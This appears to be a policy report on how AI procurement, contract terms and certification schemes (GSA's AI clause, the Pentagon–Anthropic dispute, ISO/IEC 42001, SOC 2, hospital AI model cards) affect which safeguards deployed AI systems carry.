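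People who study AI risk disagree about the ratings too. The Next Web reported in November 2026 on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement does not strictly contradict the C+, because a company can be the best in a comparison and still fall short of what its critics consider safe. But neither would be much help to a purchasing officer who wanted one reliable label.

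### What this means for selection and defaults

The evidence that procurement inertia favors weaker safeguards is weak. Microsoft's filter performed about as well as dedicated rivals in the 2025 tests, and a customer that wants a better filter can often add one without switching vendors. The safeguards on the most capable Claude models are much the same however a customer buys access. Enterprise agents have fewer published safety tests than chat agents, but it is unknown whether they are less safe.

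The county most needs a fair comparison of finished office assistants, but none is available. A fair test would give Copilot, Google's assistant and a newcomer's product the same mailbox with the same permissions, send all three the same malicious documents, and count both the leaks and the legitimate requests they refused. It would test each product twice, first on default settings and then after a competent administrator had configured it.

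The case for a default effect is stronger, at least on Google's and Amazon's platforms, where the customer already has access to filters that are off or not yet set up. Its size depends on how many customers act. If a filter catches a share d of the model's failures and a share a of customers switch it on, the average loss from the default is

(1 − a)·d

Suppose a filter that performs as well as Microsoft's did in *RealHarm* ships switched off, and 40% of customers turn it on. The other 60% miss the 48.5 failures in every 100 that it would have caught, so the average loss across all customers is about 29 per 100. The 40% is invented because the vendors' documentation gives the settings but not the share of customers who change them, and the complaints on Microsoft's forum come only from people who noticed a problem.

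On Microsoft's platform, leaving the default settings unchanged mostly favours safety. The customer keeps filters that a more active administrator might have loosened after a few complaints, but never turns on the check for instructions hidden in documents.

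## Can purchasing rules and contract terms change which safeguards are deployed?

A buyer can make stronger safeguards a condition of the sale. One county is unlikely to change a large vendor's product this way, but the US federal government buys enough to try. Since 2025 it has been writing terms for AI into its purchases, but in 2026 it also used its buying power to remove limits that a vendor had set.

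### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) in April 2025. M-25-22 instructs agencies, so it affects vendors only through the contracts those agencies write.

Much of M-25-22 concerns vendor lock-in. Before signing a contract, agencies must think about how they would leave the vendor. They must seek terms on moving data and models elsewhere, passing knowledge to a successor, and making prices transparent. They must also stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. The rules also apply to renewals, so agencies can use a renewal to add terms the original contract lacked.

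M-25-22 does not cover AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor, that people use mainly for things other than its AI. This exception spares agencies from having to review every spelling checker, but established vendors often deliver their AI assistants inside such products. The exception therefore weakens these rules where inertia is strongest.

OMB's second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order President Trump signed that July. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply basic documents, including their acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report bad answers. The memorandum covers how a model behaves but does not address an assistant that obeys instructions in a malicious email.

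### GSA's AI clause

GSA turned these instructions into a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the clause to M-25-22. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

The GSA clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent, AI-enabled office tool or similar product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, reports that the June draft still had an exception for embedded commercial products. The final version expressly names document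 and productivity tools, so it covers an assistant inside office software, which M-25-22 might not have covered.

A contractor must pass the clause down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI that handles government data. The contractor must also report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, including click-through terms. City employees who made small purchases usually had to accept the vendor's standard terms, so this override alone is a real gain for a federal buyer.

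The table separates duties about data from duties about the AI's behaviour. It draws on Wiley's alert, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and Law Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post for private buyers who want to copy the clause.

| Duty | Subject | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delete government data, and anything built from it, when the contract ends | Data | Required, with written proof |
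| Give hosting and support companies only the access they need | Data | Required |
| Report material violations | Both | Required within 72 hours |
| Answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty | Behaviour | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Report changes that weaken guardrails, lower truthfulness or increase bias | Behaviour | Within seven days of identifying the change |
| Give access to a new model before the old one goes | Behaviour | "Reasonable efforts", for 30 days (major versions) or 15 (minor ones) |
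| Let the government test the system as its staff use it | Behaviour | A government right, with "best efforts" from the vendor on tools |
| Summarise the steps an agent took | Behaviour | Only for steps the system performs and records |

The data duties are precise, and deletion, for example, covers fine-tuned model weights, search indexes and backups. The behaviour duties are less precise, and none of them sets a level of safety. The clause sets no minimum detection rate for malicious documents and doesn't require an agent to ask before it sends an email.

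The government instead gets information and the power to act on it. It may suspend use of a model at any time, and may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors on the system as configured for its users. If GSA or a large agency ran the same attacks on several products and published the scores, that could give buyers the comparison of finished office assistants they now lack. But these rights will change little if nobody uses them, and the government can have too few reviewers, as with FedRAMP's small staff.

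The seven-day deadline for reporting weakened guardrails starts only when the vendor identifies the change. Suppose an update cuts the share of malicious documents that an assistant catches from 85% to 70%, and the vendor notices three weeks later. The vendor can wait another week before reporting it, so the agency may have weaker protection for four weeks without knowing. A vendor that never tests its guardrails after an update may not identify the change, and would then have nothing to report.

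Thirty days with a successor model is useful but short. More than a third of the model changes in VentureBeat's survey took longer, so an agency might discover within the window that the new model fails but not have time to fix its application. Law Zava notes that if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Another company will often control the date, since so many buyers get their models through a cloud provider or an integrator.

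The clause also limits the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down to 25% of the order's value when the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it. If an agency has a $1 million order and shutting down costs $400,000, the agency bears at least $150,000. Some cap is reasonable because vendors could hardly price an unlimited liability, but it gives the agency another reason to keep a bad product.

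The clause may also miss older contracts, because contracting officers can add it to an existing contract but don't have to. GSA planned to include it from 6 November in its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies buy ordinary goods and services. But an agency that has a separate agreement with its office-software vendor could go without the clause until renewal. It is too early to know whether the clause has changed any product.

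### How the clause changed between drafts

GSA published a first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, a second in June, and the final text at the end of September. By then, it had removed most of what vendors and civil-liberties groups disliked.

The March draft of GSA's proposed AI contract clause went furthest in controlling how AI systems behave. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* adds that it barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft also took precedence over the vendor's terms, so together these provisions could have overridden the usage policies and trained refusals that developers rely on as safety controls. GSA dropped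 the licence in June, after strong objections from industry.

Without the licence, a vendor's ban on a particular use is less likely to conflict with the clause, so more usage policies should stay in force. An agency could still try to negotiate a broad licence for itself.

The March draft also allowed only American AI systems, a term that GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) took from M-25-22. The final rules on foreign control are narrower. A contractor need not pass them down for models whose developers publish everything, including the code and training data, or for other open-source components. This exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

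GSA also changed which subcontractors the terms must be passed to. In June, this depended on a company's role, such as developer or integrator. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data instead of who made the model, and GSA now applies them only to subcontractors that handle government data. This exempts a company that only published a model. It also means that a developer that never handles the data may have no direct obligations to the government, even though its training determines how the assistant behaves.

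GSA twice changed what its AI clause would require contractors to report within 72 hours. The March version covered security incidents (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*). The June version covered any known failure to follow the clause, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The final version covers only material violations. This will reduce trivial reports, but the contractor is the first to decide whether a violation is material.

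Most of the "unbiased AI principles" were also dropped. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about renewals under OneGov, responded with "Hallelujah" (the title of Will, 2026) and called the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. The executive order still binds agencies, however, and the government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the undefined phrase to reject a vendor whose answers they dislike.

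### European and Californian terms

The European Union has voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI, developed from terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for everything else.

The high-risk version contains many more requirements about behaviour than GSA's clause. The supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, keep logs, build in human oversight, and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. In the annexes, the two sides can record the accuracy and robustness that the system must reach. A buyer who fills these in well sets a numerical minimum, but a small town that doesn't know what number to require may end up copying the supplier's.

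These clauses closely follow the EU AI Act. Because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, a public buyer can impose those duties by contract before the law does. An ordinary office assistant would probably not count as high-risk, though, so the county's European equivalent would start from the lighter version of the clauses.

California's 2024 guidelines for state agencies distinguish an "intentional" purchase, in which the agency sets out to buy generative AI, from an "incidental" one, in which the AI comes as part of something else it buys. Bidders must disclose generative AI and describe it on a state form, and the agency's chief information officer assesses the risk of an intentional purchase before it goes ahead. Incidental purchases get lighter treatment, but someone must still check for them.

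Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors often leave performance results out of such forms. California's rule makes it harder for vendors to supply AI without the buyer knowing, but it does not ensure that their answers are complete. All three schemes rely on the vendor's own account, which only a buyer with staff to run tests can check.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Buyers can use their leverage over suppliers to remove safeguards as well as add them. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two limits on how the military could use Claude.

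Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute using the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

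The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth also said no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The label, which normally concerns dangers such as sabotage or spying, let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contractors' military work as well as from its own systems.

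The Pentagon gave two main reasons. It would not let a vendor enter the chain of command by restricting lawful use of a critical tool, and it doubted that the tool would keep working. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

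Anthropic replied that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei argued that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. He feared that the military could otherwise use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

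Both sides could claim to be protecting someone. Soldiers could die if a safeguard stopped a model in the middle of an operation. People under surveillance depend entirely on the law and those who interpret it if officials alone decide what is lawful. A contractual ban on mass surveillance matters even if the Pentagon had no plans for any, because it also restrains future officials.

### What replaced Anthropic's terms

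Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after pressure from staff and the public. In its published account, OpenAI claimed to have kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from the start, partly by running the models in its own cloud with its own safety software.

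If OpenAI's description is right, some of the protection moved from a contractual ban to technical controls that the developer operates. These controls could be stronger in practice, because a usage policy needs somebody to enforce it, or weaker, because a filter may not recognise that a harmless-looking request is part of a surveillance programme. Outsiders cannot compare the two arrangements because they cannot see how the military uses either model.

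The deal is good evidence that a large buyer can change contract terms within days, but weaker evidence that buyers alone decide those terms, because OpenAI's staff and the public got part of one limit restored.

### In the courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again in a final judgment on 27 August. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her rulings allow the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but not to punish the company by labelling it a security risk, ordering other agencies to drop it, or forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with it.

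The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military considered authorised. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the company's motives made no difference.

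The majority was not persuaded by the absence of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. GSA tries to manage the same dependence on vendor updates with notices and trial periods. Customers of almost every AI vendor have this dependence, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse certain tasks.

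Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive or subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

That threat is much stronger than the threat of losing a contract. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A vendor willing to lose one customer to keep a safeguard may not be willing to lose that customer's suppliers too.

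On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount through GSA, but the Pentagon cannot use it.

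### Did Claude's place in military systems slow its removal?

Procurement inertia, usually presented as a danger to safety, might have protected a vendor's limits in this case because the Pentagon had built Claude into systems it could not switch off quickly.

The best-known of these was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Although the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk, Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief said Claude was still in use in Maven during the American campaign in Iran, after the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a similar report from CBS News.

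Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered removal within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and about a month after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

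*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says that nobody has explained the delay. Switching costs are the most likely reason for the six-month allowance, since an official who considered a product dangerous would otherwise have removed it at once. They are also a plausible reason for the extra month, but court cases, security approvals for the new models, or ordinary lateness could also have contributed.

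Inertia therefore seems to have delayed the outcome for Anthropic by months without changing it. Seven months is quick for a determined buyer. Michael, who had every reason to describe the change as a success, even said that Maven had moved "months ago", and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. One official with access to the military's general AI platform told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, but blamed the difference on missing features such as agents, not on the choice of model.

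The delay preserved Anthropic's place as a supplier, but it is less clear that it also protected the company's limits on Claude's use. The Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic while requiring it to keep supplying Claude, and the court record as reported does not establish which usage terms applied during that period. Claude's safety training stayed in the model throughout, but the two contractual bans may have had little force once the Pentagon had rejected them.

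Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The military now uses several. This is the standard remedy for lock-in, and it weakens vendors' power over how their models are used as well as over price. A buyer with four suppliers depends less on any one of them, because it can give the work to whichever refuses least.

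As with the New York garages, the effect on safety depends on what the customer wants. A county that wants a stricter assistant would also gain from having four suppliers.

### Green buildings and accessible software

GSA's clause is too new to judge by its results, but governments have tried to change products through purchasing rules before, and two American cases had very different outcomes.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, compared California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction, with similar cities that did not. The rules did not bind private developers, but developers in cities with such a rule also adopted LEED more often. More building professionals in those cities had also become accredited in the standard.

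Cities that pass green building rules may have residents who would have wanted such buildings anyway. The matching deals with part of this problem, and Simcoe and Toffel also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on policy differences unrelated to local demand. The effect may spread through the growth in accredited professionals, since an architect who learns the standard for a city hall can use it for an office block at little extra cost.

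The size of such a spillover matters a great deal, because government is a small part of most markets. If public buyers make up a share g of the market, the total change in use of a safeguard is

g·Δ_public + (1 − g)·Δ_private

Suppose, as a made-up example, that public buyers are 10% of the market and a rule raises their use of a safety control from 20% to 100%. Use across the whole market then rises by 8 percentage points. If the rule also leads private buyers to increase their use from just 20% to 30%, that adds another 9 points, more than the rule's direct effect.

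The spillover could be larger or smaller for AI than for buildings. Once a vendor has built a way for the government to test its live product, it can offer the same thing to a bank at little cost. But a vendor can also keep a separate version for government, as Microsoft does with GCC High, and leave the commercial product unchanged. Whether the safeguards spread then depends on private buyers asking for the same terms, as Law Zava advises.

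The rules on accessible technology had less success. Since 2001, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors describe their products on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, which an industry association developed with GSA. Each vendor decides whether its product "supports" or "partially supports" a requirement. If no product meets the whole standard, an agency may buy the one that best meets the standard and the agency's other needs.

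Twenty years later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, ran automated accessibility tests on the most popular federal websites. In its 2021 report, 30% of the sites failed on their home page, and 48% failed on at least one of their three most popular pages. In GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023, fewer than 30% of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard.

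Agencies make many of these pages and documents themselves, so the figures do not measure how often vendors' forms were wrong. They do show that most of the most heavily used material fell short of the standard, even though agencies had a legal duty to buy accessible technology. Supervision was also weak, as the Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years but published no such reports between 2012 and 2023.

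The two rules differed in who checked compliance. An outside body reviews a building project before it gets a LEED certificate, while a software vendor fills in its own accessibility form and the agency may or may not test the product. Private developers could also advertise a LEED certificate to tenants. A software vendor gained little from honestly writing "partially supports" on the form if a competitor wrote "supports" and nobody checked.

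GSA's AI clause relies on both attestation and testing. A prime contractor can show compliance partly with attestations from its subcontractors, which resemble the Section 508 accessibility forms. Unlike those forms, the clause also gives the government a right to test the live system, and an agency that used it regularly would soon find out which attestations were wrong. But agencies were also free to test software before buying it under Section 508, and many lacked the staff or did not make the time.

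## Does certification select better controls or better paperwork?

GSA's clause gives federal agencies a right to test the AI they buy. Most other buyers have neither that right nor the staff to use it, so they ask for a certificate, and most vendors can supply one. Among the products in the AI Agent Index, such certificates were far more common than published safety results. Asking for certificates leads buyers to safer products only if vendors with strong controls are more likely to be certified than vendors with weak ones.

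### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, name responsible people, assess the risks of its systems and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. A certification firm then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

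SOC 2 is a security report that accountants write under rules from the American Institute of CPAs. The vendor describes its system and controls, and the accountant tests them, for example by checking whether departing staff lost their logins on time. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

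| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Certification firm | Accounting firm |
| Who chooses and pays the examiner | The vendor | The vendor |
| What the examiner checks | Procedures for managing AI | Security controls, plus others such as privacy if the vendor chooses |
| Model behaviour | The vendor needs a process for testing it | Outside the usual scope |
| Required safety level | None | None |
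| Time covered | Three years, with yearly checks | A past period |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a vendor to decide for itself how it will test its AI and what result is good enough. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all obtained the certificate for their AI platforms, although Microsoft's content filters are on by default and most of Google's are off.

The vendor also decides which products an audit covers. It can leave its suppliers out of a SOC 2 report, so a company that builds an assistant on another developer's model may have a clean report that doesn't cover the model. The report also lists controls that customers must run themselves, such as closing old accounts. If a county files the report without reading that list, former employees could still be able to log in to the audited assistant.

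SOC 2 is still worth having because an AI assistant relies on logins and permissions, and an accountant who tests those is testing safety controls. But a buyer learns very little about the model from a SOC 2 report.

### Seals that attracted worse websites

A lax certificate can be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, relying heavily on what the sites said about themselves. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared the seal's holders with other sites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). He started from a list of more than 500,000 popular sites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software downloaded programs from each site and signed up for its emails to check for spyware and spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest.

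These two figures are enough to work out who was getting the seal. If c is the untrustworthy share among certified sites and u is the share among sites in general, an untrustworthy site was r times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, where

r = [c/(1 − c)] / [u/(1 − u)]

With Edelman's figures, r is about 2.2. A certificate is good news only when r is below 1.

The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so complexity probably doesn't explain it. A more likely explanation is that sites with something to hide gain most from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too low to keep them out. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which reviewed applicants more slowly and carefully, were slightly better than average. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over more than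 1,000 yearly re-checks that the company had promised but not done.

AI vendors probably have a milder version of this problem. When nearly every vendor, good or bad, has a certificate, r is close to 1 and the buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate.

### Passing the test

Some vendors have built products for the test. The US government certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some federal payment programmes. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had cheated on certification. Certified software had to handle a standard set of drug codes, but the government said the company had typed into its program only the 16 codes that the test used.

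This would be pure proxy compliance, and it would be easy to repeat with AI. If an examiner published the 100 malicious documents it used, a vendor could train its filter to recognise those 100. An examiner therefore has to keep its attacks secret and change them often.

Encryption software is an example of the problems that slow recertification can cause. US federal agencies must generally use encryption modules that have been validated under a government standard, FIPS 140. A laboratory that the vendor pays tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's work. In the mid-2020s, many vendors waited more than a year for that review. A certificate covers one exact version, so a vendor that repairs a flaw may have to get the module validated again. In the meantime, its customers can choose either the certified module with a known flaw or the repaired one without a certificate.

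OpenSSL is a free encryption library used across the internet. In December 2013, its developers announced that a random number generator in their validated module had a bug that stopped it from working at all. Laboratories had tested the generator and passed it. The developers decided not to fix the bug because changing a validated module would take too much money and effort. The bug did no damage, since anyone who tried to use the generator would have noticed. It may even have protected users, because cryptographers suspected the generator of containing a back door. But fixing a harmful bug in a validated module would take the same money and effort.

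AI vendors change their products frequently. If renewing a certificate took a year and a vendor replaced its model every four months, each new certificate would cover a model about three versions old. Letting the old certificate cover every new model would avoid the delay, but it could then describe a product that no longer exists.

### A label for hospital AI

The largest American attempt to certify something about AI itself concerned hospitals. In December 2023, the health department announced HTI-1, a rule written by its health IT office, ONC, that set transparency requirements for AI in certified record software. That software supported care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to HHS (2023). HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) notes that ONC delayed other certification deadlines so that vendors could concentrate on the AI requirements.

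From January 2025, a vendor whose certified software included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, together often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the vendor validated it, how well it performs, and how the vendor will maintain it. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks, including those related to reliability, fairness and security.

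HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum performance, so a vendor could report a poor AUC and keep its certificate. Vendors also supplied the figures themselves. For Epic's first sepsis model, a card would presumably have given Epic's own figures, not the much lower AUC that researchers later found at Michigan. Still, a careful reader might have learned from it that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which was a good reason to test the model locally.

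### Did anyone read it?

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards became compulsory, ASTP/ONC (2025) proposed to abolish them. It wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information. It also had no evidence that the cards had led hospitals to drop a weak algorithm or test one on their own patients. In 2023 the office had predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.

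The lack of evidence deserves limited weight, because the cards had been in hospitals for a year at most, and few researchers can design, run and publish a study in that time. The office did not report how often users opened the cards. Its claim that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use them relied on reports from the vendors, who were paying for the cards.

Defenders replied that the office had considered the wrong readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that the cards were mainly for purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed the same facts about every product to compare vendors. That is plausible, because a nurse on shift has no say in which sepsis model the hospital buys. The AI governance handbook *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* includes the 31 items in its checklist for accepting a new clinical tool.

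The California Department of Justice (2026) had better evidence that hospitals needed help. It began an inquiry into hospital algorithms in 2022 and found that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals also reported that vendors kept important information secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

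This shows a need for information, but the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so its findings cannot show that the cards met the need. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but that is easy to agree with. The coalition's introduction of its own model cards in 36 health systems is stronger evidence. It suggests real demand, but also gives some support to the view that hospitals can get the cards without a federal rule.

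Vendors also had a fair complaint that the rule covered AI that came with certified record software but not similar AI sold by many other companies. The record vendors' trade association called this "simply unacceptable", and ASTP/ONC agreed that its legal powers did not let it treat similar products alike. Certification usually burdens newcomers most, but here the extra work fell on established record vendors. California answered that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies.

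### Why the label is going

ONC issued the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, vendors must still meet the model card and risk management duties until those end on 28 December.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Opposition may therefore have saved as many as 20 criteria. It did not save the model cards, even though Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the record vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

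Vendors may keep publishing the information voluntarily. But WEDI, a health technology group that opposed changing these requirements, expected features to disappear gradually. TechTarget quotes its warning that developers "may begin to remove older capabilities" once certification no longer requires them.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 items in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again at every model update. A large hospital chain can probably get what it asks for. An independent hospital tends to test less, so it needs the card more, but it also has less bargaining power to get the same information through a contract.

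Another option is to certify the hospital instead of the software. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes a new AI certification that the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, designed for rural clinics as well as large health systems. A visiting examiner can ask whether anyone at the hospital has tested the sepsis model, which the vendor's documents can't show. But if the examiner asks only for a policy on testing, this certificate will have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

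### Europe lets most vendors assess themselves

The EU AI Act will require a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law, before a vendor can sell it. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and deciding who gets public benefits, the vendor does the check itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

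Vendors can also rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a system built to these standards meets the requirements they cover. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create that presumption. That standard largely covers risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights, so the European bodies have been writing a separate standard for quality management.

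Their work ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, European buyers cannot rely on a CE mark as evidence that a hiring tool meets the Act.

Self-assessment under the Act carries much greater penalties than the accessibility forms that American software vendors fill in, though it sounds just as weak. A vendor that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That could make vendors honest if authorities investigate often enough. The Act also has a sensible rule for updates. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but a vendor can include some planned changes in the original one. A vendor could therefore retrain a model on schedule without a new assessment if it had described and assessed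 the retraining beforehand.

### Who can afford a certificate?

Certification has large fixed costs, which favour vendors with many customers. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At €330,000, setup costs €33 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers and €6,600 per customer for one with 50. Established medical or industrial suppliers may pay much less, because many already have such a system.

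In the United States, ONC expects the HTI-5 rule to save vendors $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in total at present value, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ASTP/ONC counted 707 active certifications in June 2025, so the saving averages about $153,000 a year per certification. That sum would matter little to Epic, but a small developer could hire an engineer with it. The estimate covers all the changes in the rule, and the share due to the model cards is unknown. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring more competitors into the market.

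Delay can matter as much as money. A new company cannot get a SOC 2 Type 2 report until its controls have run for the full period the accountant examines. If the county requires such a report and will renew or replace its current contract in two months, the new company cannot qualify, however good its product is.

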